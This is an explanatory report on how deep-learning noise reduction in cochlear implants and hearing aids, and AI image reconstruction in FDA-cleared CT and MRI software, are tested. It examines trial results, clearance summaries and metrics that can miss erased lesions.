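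Experienced users have had years to get used to one coding strategy, which puts a new one at a disadvantage when it is tested in a single session. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century* describes a study that avoided this problem by comparing ACE with two other strategies in 12 newly implanted people.

Computed metrics are poorly suited to cochlear implants. HASPI models the filtering of the inner ear, which an implant bypasses. STOI compares envelopes, which are roughly what an implant transmits, and Borjigin and colleagues cite a study in which it predicted implant users' scores better than other measures did. But in their own tests, STOI scores improved less than PESQ or SI-SDR scores, probably because they were already near the ceiling. The implant users had much more room to improve, since they understood only 33% to 57% of the words in the unprocessed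 recordings.

### Imitating an implant for normal-hearing listeners

Researchers often simulate an implant with a vocoder and test people with normal hearing, who are much easier to recruit. The vocoder splits speech into bands, extracts the envelope of each and uses it to control the strength of an artificial sound:

y(t) = Σₖ eₖ(t) · cₖ(t)

Here eₖ is the envelope of band k, and the carrier cₖ is a tone or narrow-band noise at that band's frequency. The result sounds like a harsh whisper.

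Huang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *ElectrodeNet*, used this method for a network that imitates ACE. They trained the network on clean speech and the envelopes ACE extracts from that speech, then tested it with STOI and with normal-hearing listeners who heard vocoded Mandarin. A version that also learned to select bands scored about the same as ACE or slightly higher. A vocoder suits this comparison because its distortions affect the network and ACE alike.

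A vocoder test with normal-hearing listeners can weed out a network that garbles speech, but it is a worse guide to how much a patient will benefit. A basic vocoder doesn't simulate the spread of current, the narrow range between audible and uncomfortable stimulation, or the patchy survival of nerve fibres. Nor does the test capture the effects of years of deafness and months of learning to use the implant. These omissions can bias the result either way, since a normal-hearing listener has a healthy nerve but little practice with the sound. Only tests with implant users can measure the size of the benefit.

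### Approval in the United States

Cochlear implants are class III devices, so each needs premarket approval, which FDA grants after reviewing evidence of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer must then file a supplement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, which can include new sound processing. FDA regulates professionally fitted hearing aids much less strictly.

One recent supplement concerns the HiResolution Bionic Ear System from Advanced Bionics, a sister company of Phonak. FDA's order of 22 July 2026 covers supplement 167 to a 1996 application. The company had filed the supplement almost 18 months earlier. It extends the implant to people aged five or older with profound hearing loss in one ear, and does not change how the implant processes sound.

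Evidence for processing changes is harder to inspect. The FDA publishes detailed summaries for original approvals and the most substantial supplements, but usually only a short description for the rest. Trial registries fill part of the gap. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Evaluation of a Cochlear Implant Sound Processor*, Advanced Bionics planned to enrol 24 adult users to compare a new processor and its software with the older Naída CI Q90. Each participant served as their own control, which accounts for the wide differences between users. But the trial compared two complete products, so a supplement for DNN noise reduction would also need a comparison in which the only change is whether the network is on or off.

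By late 2026, no large manufacturer was clearly selling an implant processor that used a deep neural network (DNN) to reduce noise. Cochlear lists directional microphones, automatic scene detection and improved noise reduction for its processors up to the Nucleus 8 and Kanso 3, but no DNN. On its *hearing solutions and products* page, Advanced Bionics advertises AI that adapts the settings of its Marvel processors to the surroundings.

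The most likely exception is the company's Integro CI. *Advanced Bionics Receives TÜV Approval for Integro CI Cochlear Implant Platform* (2026), a company release from October, promises "AI-powered processing" based on Phonak technology. That phrase could mean DNN noise reduction or another system that chooses settings automatically. TÜV is a European certifier, so its approval does not allow sales in the United States. Quartr's *Sonova (SOON) H2 25/26 earnings summary* (2026) says that the parent company expected to launch a new implant processor in the second half of its 2026/27 financial year (October to March).

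People who already have an implant may also get new processing. Hearing Health Matters' *Cochlear Announces FDA Approval of Nucleus Nexa Smart Cochlear Implant System* quotes Cochlear's technology chief as saying updates to the implant's internal software can add features after surgery.

### Cleaning the sound or producing the pulses

A front-end network, which cleans the audio before the usual coding, can delete a quiet consonant or leave noise that displaces speech from the bands the coding selects. Evaluators can listen to the network's output and score it with ordinary speech metrics, but audio that scores well can still produce a poor pulse pattern.

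Deep ACE is the best known of the end-to-end networks, which produce the band values directly. *Low-Power End-to-End Cochlear Implant Speech Denoising with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Deep ACE's designers adapted a network for separating talkers so that it removes noise and predicts the pulse pattern in one step. Deep ACE has an algorithmic delay of 2 milliseconds, the same as standard ACE. The 2026 paper rebuilds Deep ACE from units that communicate in brief spikes, which aims to use less power. Another successor, Fused Deep ACE, is for people with two implants. According to *Prediction of Auditory Performance in Cochlear Implants Using Machine Learning Methods*, it exchanges information between the two sides to preserve cues to where a sound comes from.

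The two designs also tend to make different errors because developers train them on different targets. In Tahmasebi and Nogueira's comparison, the front-end network learned to match the clean waveform. The end-to-end network learned to minimise the squared error between its band values and those that ACE produces from clean sound, after compression.

Compression makes faint sounds contribute more to the squared error. If it maps a 40 dB range of sound evenly onto values from 0 to 1, a vowel at the top of the range has a value of 1, and a consonant 20 dB weaker has a value of 0.5. Deleting the consonant then adds 0.5², or 25%, as much squared error as deleting the vowel. In the uncompressed waveform, it would add only 1% as much, because the consonant has 1% of the vowel's energy. Training an end-to-end network on compressed values therefore penalizes the loss of quiet consonants more heavily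 than training it on the waveform.

This design can still blur speech sounds. If noise makes it equally likely that a high-frequency band should be at 0.8 (a final "s") or 0 (silence), the value with the lowest expected squared error is 0.4. The user then gets the same weak pulses whether the word was "cat" or "cats". This error is hard to find because the design produces no cleaned audio to play back. Evaluators have to compare the pulse pattern with the one for clean speech, band by band, around the sounds most at risk. In Tahmasebi and Nogueira's version, a conventional final step still fits the values into the user's electrical range, which should limit the risk of uncomfortable stimulation.

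An end-to-end network also reproduces the faults of the strategy it copies. Essaid, Kheddar and Batel (2025), in *Enhancing Cochlear Implant Signal Coding with Scaled Dot-Product Attention*, trained a network to generate electrode patterns and converted the patterns back into audio. The audio scored 0.603 on STOI, against 0.613 for ACE. This shows that a network can nearly match ACE, but it gives patients no reason to switch.

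### Two networks and thirteen implant users

In their trial, Borjigin and colleagues tested two front-end networks. One was a fairly small recurrent network, which processes sound in sequence and keeps a memory of what came before. The other was SepFormer, a leading network for separating talkers, which they included to show how much benefit was possible. They trained both on about 30 hours of noisy speech and tested them on sentences and voices from a different collection.

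Users listened to the recordings through a cable connected to their own processors and did not know which version was playing. The noise was either a steady hiss or babble from two women, and the target talker was a man. The table gives the estimated percentage of words that users understood.

| Noise and SNR | Unprocessed | Recurrent network | SepFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 5 dB | 42 | 54 | 63 |
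| Steady, 10 dB | 57 | 69 | 78 |
| Babble, 5 dB | 33 | 54 | 60 |
| Babble, 10 dB | 48 | 69 | 75 |

The gains in babble matter more because older noise reduction helps little there. Borjigin and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that raised implant users' scores by 19% in steady noise and 7% in babble from 20 talkers, but did not significantly raise them in babble from four. Goehring and Monaghan also found larger benefits for implant users (about 30–40%) than for hearing-aid users (up to 14%). They suggest this is because implant users struggle even in mild noise, where a network has less to remove.

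The gains in the table match at 5 and 10 dB because the statistical model assumed the benefit was the same at both, so the table can't show whether the networks help more at one SNR than the other. Each estimate also has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way, although comparisons within the same people are more precise.

Neither network could run in a real implant in the form tested, because both decided what to remove using sound from later in the recording, which a live processor can't wait for. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of a product's performance. One of the four authors worked for MED-EL.

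The networks may also have learned to keep the strongest voice, whether or not it is the target. In the training mixtures, the target was always 1 to 10 dB stronger than the background, so a network could lower its loss this way. The test used the same kind of mixture, so it could not reveal the problem. In a café, the strongest voice may belong to a stranger at the next table. A trial with the target quieter than the competing talker would show whether the networks remove the target's voice.

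Users also rated the quality of the processed speech at 10 dB SNR. In steady noise, their ratings of the recurrent network's output were within 0.03 points of those for clean speech on a five-point scale. Yet they understood only about 69% of its words, compared with an average of about 80% in quiet. The size of this gap is uncertain with so few people, but it is consistent with some of the lost speech leaving no audible trace. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the small network needed no further improvement.

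### Front-end against end-to-end

Tahmasebi and Nogueira compared the front-end and end-to-end designs in nine people with two implants, testing one ear. Users tried to follow a woman while a man spoke, or the reverse, at an SNR chosen for each person (5 dB for eight and 0 dB for the ninth). Both networks beat standard ACE, the front-end one by about 20 points for the female target and 40 for the male. The end-to-end network scored highest, at 59% for the female target and 71% for the male, but its lead over the front-end network was significant only for the female target. Both networks were trained specifically to separate male from female voices, so the results may not hold for two talkers of the same sex.

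Neither network significantly changed scores in quiet, although a test of nine people can't rule out a small loss. Developers need to test in quiet because a network that helps in noise could do harm there.

The results were different for music. The researchers used both designs to make the singing louder relative to the instruments, and users rated ten short excerpts. The computed metric was the correlation between each network's pulse pattern and the one ACE produces from the separate, clean tracks. The end-to-end network scored higher on this metric for music as well as speech. But users found the singing clearer and the music more enjoyable with the front-end network, and they did not rate the end-to-end network significantly better than ACE on either question.

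Tahmasebi and Nogueira attribute this to the training target. Engineers designed ACE mainly for voices, so its patterns for instruments are poor examples to learn from. If they are right, the fault is an optimization artefact, because training optimized for similarity to ACE while users wanted good music. The metric also measured similarity to ACE, so it did not reveal the fault. Alternatively, the singing may have sounded more strongly boosted in one version, and users may have preferred that. The researchers boosted it by 6 dB in the front-end version and by a calculated equivalent of 1.28 dB in the pulse pattern of the end-to-end version, but those amounts may not have sounded equal.

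### A network in the other ear

Implant users can already benefit from DNN noise reduction if they wear a hearing aid in the other ear. In *DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise*, Kolberg, Holbert and colleagues (2025) fitted 11 such people, aged 71 to 89, with the Phonak Audéo Sphere. Speech and babble came from the same loudspeaker, at an SNR of 5 dB for ten people and 0 dB for the other.

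| Devices in use | Words understood in babble |
|---|---|
| Implant alone | 39% |
| Implant and aid, no noise reduction | 60% |
| Implant and aid, DNN noise reduction | 79% |

The aid therefore added 21 points without the network and 40 with it. The headline figure of 40 includes the benefit of wearing any hearing aid, and the network itself added 19 points. Every participant improved when the network was on. The implant's settings stayed the same, so the study provides no evidence about a network inside an implant.

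The comparison program had no noise reduction, so some of the 19 points might also have come from conventional processing. That share is probably small, because Kolberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which conventional noise reduction in the aid did not help such users in noise. Some participants scored close to the maximum, and this ceiling effect may have hidden part of the benefit. Two participants had used their implants for only about six weeks, so their implant-alone scores may have been lower than they would be after more practice, which would overstate the aid's contribution. All four authors worked at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group.

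### When a hearing aid changes who gets an implant

Clinics decide who is eligible for an implant partly by testing how well people understand speech with hearing aids. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, requires a sentence score below 60% in the best aided condition. An implant's approved indication for use can contain a similar rule. FDA's *Neuro Cochlear Implant System* (2021) limits that implant to adults with severe-to-profound loss in both ears who score 50% or less with well-fitted aids, in quiet or noise. A better hearing aid raises the score and can make a patient ineligible even if their unaided hearing is unchanged.

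In a 2024 Mayo Clinic study, Saoji and colleagues measured this effect with the Phonak Audéo Sphere. Five of the 10 patients had come for an implant assessment. The other five already had an implant in one ear and took the test with only the hearing aid in the other ear. The table shows average sentence scores in babble.

| SNR | Calm program | Conventional noise reduction | DNN noise reduction |
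|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 59% | 63% | 82% |
| 5 dB | 36% | 44% | 67% |

At 5 dB, the average patient would qualify under the 60% rule with conventional noise reduction but not with the network. The outcome also depends on whether the audiologist turns the network on by selecting its program by hand. In automatic mode, the aid turns it on only in surroundings louder than about 70 dB SPL. The test plays speech at 60 dB SPL, so an audiologist who leaves the aid on automatic would probably test the patient without the network. Medicare's rule does not specify the loudness, background noise or sentences for the test.

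A higher score may correctly show that the patient can do without surgery if the network works as well in daily life as in the test, but otherwise the patient may lose access to an implant because of a benefit that exists mainly in the sound booth. In the trial by Folkeard and colleagues, the same network alone brought no significant gain in babble at 0 dB with speech and noise from different directions, which gives some reason for concern. Those participants had milder hearing loss and looser earpieces, however, so the two results don't contradict each other. Saoji's study was small, and staff of Phonak's parent company co-wrote the paper.

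Computed scores aren't accurate enough to decide an individual case. HASPI predicted results about 10 to 15 points higher than the patients achieved, an error large enough to put someone on the wrong side of the threshold. Saoji and colleagues suggest that people referred for implants may understand less speech than others with the same audiogram, a difference that a metric based on the audiogram would not detect.

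They also used phase inversion to measure how much the network improves the SNR. A tester plays the mixture twice, the second time with the noise waveform inverted, and records the aid's two outputs, a and b. If the aid processes both mixtures the same way, the speech in the output is (a + b)/2 and the noise is (a − b)/2. The network improved the SNR by 4 to 5 dB. The method could also help evaluators find deletions by checking the separated speech for missing consonants.

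An improvement of that size makes a test at 5 dB with the network roughly as hard as one at 10 dB without it. Saoji and colleagues therefore propose testing at 0 dB, or testing each ear with single words in quiet. A harder noise test would need adjusting again whenever hearing aids improved. Single words in quiet would largely remove the effect of noise reduction on the decision, but would not measure how well patients follow speech in noise, where many have the most trouble.

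## Reading the clearance file of an AI image reconstruction

Software that reconstructs or cleans up medical images usually gets a lighter review than a cochlear implant, because most imaging devices are class II and need 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. The manufacturer's summary in FDA's database may be the only public account of how the company tested its network. FDA's reviewers see more than the summary, so they may have checked details that it leaves out.

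### Why general claims come with general evidence

To be substantially equivalent, a new product must have the same intended use as its predicate. If it works differently, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer can meet this standard without measuring how often radiologists reach the right diagnosis with either product.

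The evidence depends on the indication for use, which is very general for many imaging devices, according to Delfino and colleagues. The indication for a recent GE MRI scanner, for example, covers images of the structures and functions of the entire body. Manufacturers support such indications with laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. In its guidance on MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and X-ray devices, FDA also asks for sample clinical images to show that the system can produce diagnostic-quality images. Manufacturers generally don't provide results for a particular task, such as finding small liver tumours.

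Delfino and colleagues, who give their own views and not FDA's, offer three reasons for this approach. First, FDA tries to ask for consistent evidence for products of the same type, even as the technology changes. Second, it follows a "least burdensome" principle, and requiring a clinical study of every possible task would violate it. Third, computed measurements can sometimes replace clinical tests.

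There is a strong argument that testing every diagnostic task would be too burdensome. Subtle Medical's CT software, which FDA cleared in May 2026, covers 12 body regions. With five diagnostic tasks per region and 100 patients per task, a full set of studies would need 6,000 scans, each interpreted by several readers. A manufacturer could still test the two or three tasks on which a network is most likely to fail, such as finding small, faint lesions.

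The other two reasons are weaker. Asking for the same evidence as before makes less sense when a network can produce hallucinations, which older methods rarely did. Delfino and colleagues themselves see a need for new computed measurements that could stand in for task-based tests.

### What phantom tests assume

Most of the laboratory tests use a phantom, an object of known shape and material that takes the patient's place in the scanner.

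| Measurement | What the tester does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation transfer function (MTF) | Scans a thin wire and applies a Fourier transform to its blurred image | How much contrast survives at each fineness of detail |
| Noise power spectrum (NPS) | Scans a uniform phantom, subtracts the average and applies a Fourier transform to the rest | Whether the noise is fine grain or coarse blotches |
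| Contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) | Divides the difference in brightness between an object and its background by the noise | How far the object stands out from the grain |
| Low-contrast detectability | Has people or a model observer look for faint discs | The faintest or smallest disc they can find |

Engineers developed the MTF and the NPS for linear systems. In a linear system, the image of two objects together is the sum of their separate images, and doubling an object's contrast doubles its brightness in the image. A tester can therefore measure blur with a wire and noise with a plain cylinder of water, then combine the two to predict how well any lesion will show up. One common formula for the detectability index, d′, does this:

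d′² = ∫ |W(f)|² T(f)² / N(f) df

Here W is the strength of the lesion's pattern at each spatial frequency f, T is the share of contrast that is preserved, and N is the noise power. A higher d′ means the lesion is easier to detect.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose a network leaves brightness differences of more than 10 units alone but shrinks smaller ones to a tenth. A bright wire comes through unchanged, so the measurement shows no loss of resolution. Noise of ±3 units in the plain phantom shrinks to ±0.3, so the formula predicts that d′ rises tenfold for every lesion. But a faint lesion that is 6 units brighter than its surroundings stays below 10 units even with the noise added, so the network shrinks it to 0.6. Its CNR was 6/3 = 2 and is now 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the lesion is no easier to detect, and its contrast on the screen is a tenth of what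 it was.

Testers can reduce this problem with the task transfer function (TTF), a version of the MTF measured at the dose of interest on an object with contrast close to the lesion's. Low-contrast detectability tests on the processed images also help, because they use faint objects.

Neither method adds anatomy to the phantom, though. How a network treats a spot can depend on what surrounds it, and a round disc in plain plastic is about the simplest image a network can process. A tumour beside a blood vessel in a textured liver is much harder, and measurements of wires, cylinders and discs don't predict what the network will do with it.

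### Four files side by side

| Product and decision date | Claim | Predicate | Patient images | Readers | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Deep Learning Image Reconstruction, April 2019 | CT images of the head and whole body | ASiR-V, GE's older method | 60 cases | 9, three per case | Phantom results and ratings against ASiR-V |
| The same, revised, February 2022 | The same | The 2019 version | 40 cases | 6, three per case | Phantom results and ratings against ASiR-V |
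| Subtle Medical SubtleHD-CT, May 2026 | Enhancement of CT images from any scanner | ClariCT.AI, a rival denoiser | 270 cases | Number not given | d′ and noise in phantoms, average ratings, all against the unprocessed image |
| AIRS Medical SwiftMR, March 2026 | Enhancement of MRI images of all body parts | An earlier SwiftMR | Number not given | None described | SNR and sharpness against the unprocessed image |

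None of the four claims mentions a disease, and none of the summaries reports how many lesions readers found or missed. Only the 2019 GE summary describes testing the new product and its predicate on the same data. Subtle Medical and AIRS Medical compared their outputs with the unprocessed images. That comparison can show that a product improves an image by some measure, but not that it does so as safely as the predicate.

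### GE's CT reconstruction

ASiR-V, an iterative method, repeatedly adjusts an image until it fits both the measurements and a statistical model of the noise. GE replaced part of that model with a neural network. Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a copy of the 2019 file, lists about ten bench tests, including resolution measured with a tungsten wire in water, the noise power spectrum and the detection of low-contrast objects by a model observer. GE concluded that the network introduced no new risks.

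The bench tests overlap heavily with the network's design goals. GE designed and trained the network to reproduce the noise texture of filtered back projection, as judged by NPS plots, while matching ASiR-V on noise, low-contrast detectability, resolution and streaks. GE then tested those same properties. Good results show that the engineers met their goals, but are weak evidence that the network has no optimization artefacts. GE used both phantom and patient data to build the network, so it may handle phantoms unusually well.

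The nine radiologists rated each scan's diagnostic quality on a five-point scale. They also compared the two versions side by side for sharpness, noise texture and the evenness of that texture. These ratings are opinions about the images, so GE could not check them against a known answer as it could with diagnoses. Higher ratings do not guarantee more accurate diagnoses. In a liver CT study that Delfino and colleagues cite, radiologists rated the AI images higher but found fewer tumours in them.

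GE had one radiologist look specifically at low-contrast and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis, where a denoising network is most likely to fail. The radiologist confirmed that the images were of diagnostic quality, but the summary doesn't give the number of lesions, so a reader can't tell how extensive this check was.

Both methods used the same raw data, and therefore the same X-ray dose. This makes the comparison fair, but the result doesn't show how far a hospital can lower the dose. GE Healthcare (2019) advertised the "low dose capabilities of iterative reconstruction" when it announced the clearance. That claim is reasonable if the network also matches ASiR-V at low doses, but a hospital that lowers its dose because of the network is making a different comparison, between a new low-dose image and the old full-dose one.

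For the 2022 version, GE changed the network's architecture and retrained it. According to Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* entry for that year, the predicate was the 2019 network, but GE again compared the new network's images with ASiR-V's. Using the same comparison each time makes it harder for small losses to build up unnoticed. If each version only had to match the one before, five updates could each lose 2% of faint lesions, too few for a small test to detect, and together lose almost 10%. But the summary includes no direct comparison of the old and new networks, which a hospital installing the update would want.

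The 2022 bench tests added a children's phantom and a low-dose protocol for lung cancer screening, which partly answers the question about dose. The reader study was smaller than in 2019. Its six radiologists rated the network's images significantly higher than ASiR-V's, but three of them read mainly body and limb scans and the other three read neurological ones. The 2019 study also had a group that read heart and blood-vessel scans, and the indication still includes both.

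### Subtle Medical's CT denoiser

SubtleHD-CT works on finished images instead of raw scanner data, so a hospital can use it with scanners from different manufacturers. The main endpoint in FDA's published summary is the detectability index, d′, which Subtle Medical calculated for simulated round lesions in three phantoms. To pass, the product had to keep d′ at least as high after processing as before, and it did so on every task.

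This is better evidence than a noise measurement alone, because d′ accounts for both blur and noise. The faintest lesions were also realistically faint, with a contrast as low as 3 Hounsfield units on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. But Subtle Medical describes d′ as an estimate from the image's resolution and noise properties, which suggests a formula like the one above. If the company measured resolution on high-contrast inserts, such as air or bone, the formula could predict an improvement for faint lesions that the network does not produce. The summary does not give the contrast at which the company measured resolution for the 3-unit lesion.

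Some of the other pass marks are very loose. One appears to require the average frequency of the noise to stay within 0.5 cycles per millimetre of its value before processing. Images can't contain detail finer than one cycle per two pixels. Six of the listed phantom scans had pixels 0.977 mm wide, so their limit was 1/(2 × 0.977), or about 0.51 cycles per millimetre. For those scans, the network could have turned fine grain into broad smears and still met this criterion.

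In the reader study, radiologists saw the original and processed images side by side and scored whether the processed one was as useful for diagnosis. A score of 3 meant equally useful, and the product passed with an average of 3 or better. An average can hide a small number of much worse images. If 240 of the 270 images scored 3, 20 were slightly better at 4 and 10 were far worse at 1, the average would be exactly 3.

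The criterion for artefacts was stricter as written, requiring that the software introduce none that could affect diagnosis "in any image". But the reported result is again an average, of 2 or better on a three-point scale, which can't show that every image met the criterion. A count of the images that received the lowest score from any reader would have been more useful and would have taken no extra work.

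Subtle Medical validated the measured performance only on images from filtered back projection, at standard or higher doses, and warns that results with iterative or deep-learning reconstructions may be unknown. The reader study included images from these other reconstructions, but the summary doesn't report their scores separately. The indication for use doesn't include this restriction and covers CT images from any scanner. A hospital whose scanner already reconstructs images with GE's network could therefore use the product as indicated, even though the phantom evidence doesn't cover those images.

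Subtle Medical advises radiologists to use the processed image alongside the original, which lets them check whether a detail was there before processing. This safeguard works less well if the hospital has lowered the dose and the original is too noisy for them to tell.

### SwiftMR

SwiftMR cleans up finished MRI images. More than 1,700 centres use it, according to company figures in AuntMinnie's *AIRS Medical's SwiftMR cleared to work alongside OEM AI tools*. The March 2026 summary that FDA published with its clearance letter gives two pass criteria, and neither involves a radiologist. At the lowest denoising setting, the signal-to-noise ratio had to rise by at least 40% in at least 90% of the data. SwiftMR also had to reduce the full width at half maximum (the width of a feature halfway up its brightness peak) by at least 0.13%.

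A 40% rise in SNR roughly makes up for halving the scan time. The SNR of an MRI scan grows with the square root of the time spent collecting data, so halving that time leaves √0.5, or 71%, of the SNR, and 0.71 × 1.4 ≈ 1. The 40% figure alone gives little information about how the software achieves the gain. Averaging each pixel with one neighbour would raise the SNR by 41% if their noise were independent, but it would also blur the image.

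The width criterion rules out that kind of blurring, but it requires almost no sharpening, since 0.13% of a 2 mm blood vessel is less than 0.003 mm. A network that shrank every faint difference, like the one in the earlier example, could meet both criteria by sharpening strong edges very slightly, and it would still dim faint lesions. The criteria also allow up to 10% of the data to fail them, and the summary doesn't explain what went wrong there.

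The March clearance covers images that a scanner manufacturer's own network has already processed. These images made up 18.8% of the validation data. AIRS Medical reports that the earlier processing did not harm performance or anatomical accuracy, but the summary gives no method or result for that check. Running two networks in sequence deserves closer testing because the second can't recover a lesion that the first has removed, and it may sharpen a false detail from the first and make that detail more convincing.

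AIRS Medical's marketing goes beyond these tests. AuntMinnie reports the company's example of a brain scan cut from 15 minutes to 9 on a GE scanner that already used GE's network. *AI-Powered MRI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance for Use with Deep Learning* (Hall, 2026) quotes the company's head of product as saying the clearance confirms that SwiftMR "meets the standard for quality". The standard in the summary is a set of SNR and sharpness thresholds. The validation data included scans shortened by up to half, but the summary describes no test of whether radiologists reach the same diagnosis from the 9-minute scan as from the 15-minute one.

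FDA cleared another version in July 2026, with the March version as its predicate. FDA's new summary keeps the same pass marks for image enhancement but adds details of the training data. All 30,400 people in the training data came from institutions in South Korea and were scanned on Siemens, GE or Philips machines. The validation data also included scans from Canon, Esaote, Fonar and Fujifilm machines, which is a useful test of unfamiliar equipment, but the summary gives no separate results for them.

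The July version added a feature that automatically removes unwanted tissue before the software flattens a stack of images into a single view. AIRS Medical compared the network's outlines with those that medical professionals drew on 78 scans, and analysed the results by age, sex and scanner manufacturer. This test was more informative because removing tissue, unlike "enhancement", is a defined task with an answer to check against.

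### Artificial lesions in real scans

Manufacturers can make bench tests more realistic without running a large reader study. GE did so for a new version of AIR Recon DL, its MRI reconstruction network, which FDA cleared in December 2025. According to the file that Innolitics reproduces, GE inserted small synthetic objects into the raw data of four brain scans before reconstruction. The objects varied in size and brightness, and GE chose them to be hard to detect.

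The inserts had a higher contrast-to-noise ratio than with the predicate device and about the same contrast. The contrast result is more reassuring, because a network that dimmed faint objects would have lowered it. The inserts were also surrounded by real anatomy instead of plastic. But four brains are a small sample for a product indicated for every part of the body, and GE measured the inserts' brightness without testing whether anyone could find them.

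GE also checked the apparent diffusion coefficient, which doctors use to measure how freely water moves in tissue. Low values can indicate a tumour. In the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, the coefficient should not change with the strength of the diffusion setting. The new version gave consistent values, but the predicate's values fell significantly as the setting increased. GE attributes the difference to a noise-related bias, not to false detail generated by a network. But the predicate was already a cleared product, and the public learned of this error from its successor's file.

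For image quality in general, GE relied on one radiologist, who reviewed 34 sets of images and judged them excellent.

### Products with narrower claims

Delfino and colleagues explain that manufacturers who choose a more specific indication must provide data for that specific task. Subtle Medical chose a somewhat more specific indication for AiMIFY, which FDA cleared in August 2024. The software exaggerates the brightening that a gadolinium contrast agent produces in some brain lesions. Its indication lists three measurements of that brightening, including CNR, so the company had to test them on scans with real disease.

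Innolitics' *AiMIFY (1.x)* describes a test set of 95 brain scans, which included tumours and multiple sclerosis. The pass mark was an average improvement of at least 50% in each measurement, and the results ranged from 62% to 560%. Three neuroradiologists also judged that lesions had significantly better contrast, clearer borders and more visible internal structure. The company examined how often false lesions appeared and used the findings to describe the product's limitations, which is more than the four general files report. However, seeing a lesion more clearly is different from finding one that would otherwise be missed, and the indication includes no claim about diagnosis.

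GE's Pristina Recon DL is reconstruction software for 3D mammography, which builds a stack of breast images from X-rays taken at several angles. GE's 3D mammography systems need premarket approval, according to Beudamed's *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a copy of an FDA record. GE HealthCare (2025) announced FDA's authorization of Pristina Recon DL in November 2025, and Medical Device Network reports that a company study supported the application.

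GE HealthCare's *Elevate readers' experience with deep learning reconstruction in 3D mammography* (2025) claims that readers detect masses and clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer) better with the company's deep learning reconstruction than with its older one. The claim is based on 19,680 readings by eight readers. They worked with modelled clinical data, so researchers can know exactly where each lesion is. The result depends on how closely the modelled lesions resemble real ones, but a network that erased microcalcifications would have a good chance of failing this test.

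GE also ran a preference study with 140 cases and eight radiologists, who preferred the new images in more than 99% of evaluations. That result alone would not have shown whether detection had improved. The general CT files rely mostly on this kind of evidence.

### Questions to ask of any file

A hospital or outside evaluator can work through most files in under an hour with these questions:

1. Does the brochure claim more than the indication for use? Lower dose, shorter scans and better detection each need their own evidence.
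2. Did the manufacturer run the predicate on the same images? If not, the next step is to look up the predicate's file in FDA's database and follow the chain back to the last direct comparison.
3. What would the test results have looked like if the network had erased a small, faint lesion? If they would have looked the same, the test provides no evidence on that point.
4. Could a plausible product have failed the pass mark? Pixel size or the effect of simple blurring is often enough for a rough calculation.
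5. Does the file report the worst cases or only averages? The manufacturer should be able to supply the number of images that any reader scored as worse than the original.
6. Did readers have to find something with a known answer, or only rate what they saw? The number of readers and whether they knew which image was which also matter.
7. Do the test images match the hospital's own scanners, doses, patients and existing software? Results for the closest subgroup are more useful than the overall figure.

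If the manufacturer can't answer the third question for a diagnosis the hospital depends on, the hospital should keep conventional images available for that diagnosis until someone has tested the AI reconstruction on it.

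## Testing whether a diagnosis survives the reconstruction

A useful test should give a worse result if a network erases a small, faint lesion. But the erasure would barely change many of the measurements in the clearance files, or the two scores that researchers most often use to compare reconstructions. A task-based test is more likely to detect it, because readers or a model observer have to find lesions that the tester already knows about. Several groups have run such tests on AI reconstructions, including the GE network that FDA first cleared in 2019.

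### Pixel error and structural similarity

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error that many networks minimise in training. Many papers convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is in decibels and rises as RMSE falls.

SSIM compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window x in the output and the matching window y in the reference,

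SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ measures how far the two windows vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1. The software slides the window across the image and averages the results.

Small losses barely change that average. Suppose a lesion 5 pixels wide vanishes from an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the window is 11 pixels wide. The window overlaps the lesion at only 225 of its 262,144 positions, a square of 15 by 15 pixels. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 at all of them, the average would drop by less than 0.001. By comparison, smoothing away the noise raised SSIM by 0.58 in the simulations by Li and colleagues.

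### A lesion that disappears

Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain scan from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data. They then reconstructed the image with a conventional method and with a neural network, at fourfold and eightfold acceleration.

| Acceleration | Conventional method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Lesion visible | Lesion visible |
| Eightfold | Lesion gone, image obviously poor | Lesion gone, image looks good enough for diagnosis |

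The network's eightfold image had a lower RMSE than the conventional fourfold image, even though only the conventional image still showed the lesion. As with the smooth 100-pixel patch that lost its lesion, small improvements at most pixels outweighed large errors at a few.

The conventional method also lost the lesion at eightfold acceleration, so the likely cause is the missing data, not the network. But the failure looked different in the two images. A radiologist would probably reject the conventional image and ask for another scan, but would have no reason to reject the network's. Under the definition Granstedt and colleagues use, the missing lesion is therefore a hallucination only in the network's image. This is one lesion in one scan, chosen to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen.

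### Higher ratings, fewer lesions found

Delfino and colleagues give a real-world example, *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* by Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), a study of 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had two CT scans in the same breath hold, one at the standard dose and one at a dose 65% lower. The researchers reconstructed the standard scan by filtered back projection and the low-dose scan with a neural network. Three radiologists then looked for lesions and rated the images.

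| | Standard dose, filtered back projection | Low dose, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| SNR in metastases | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Lesions found, of 161 | 159 | 136 |
| Lesions of 5 mm or less found, of 65 | 63 | 47 |
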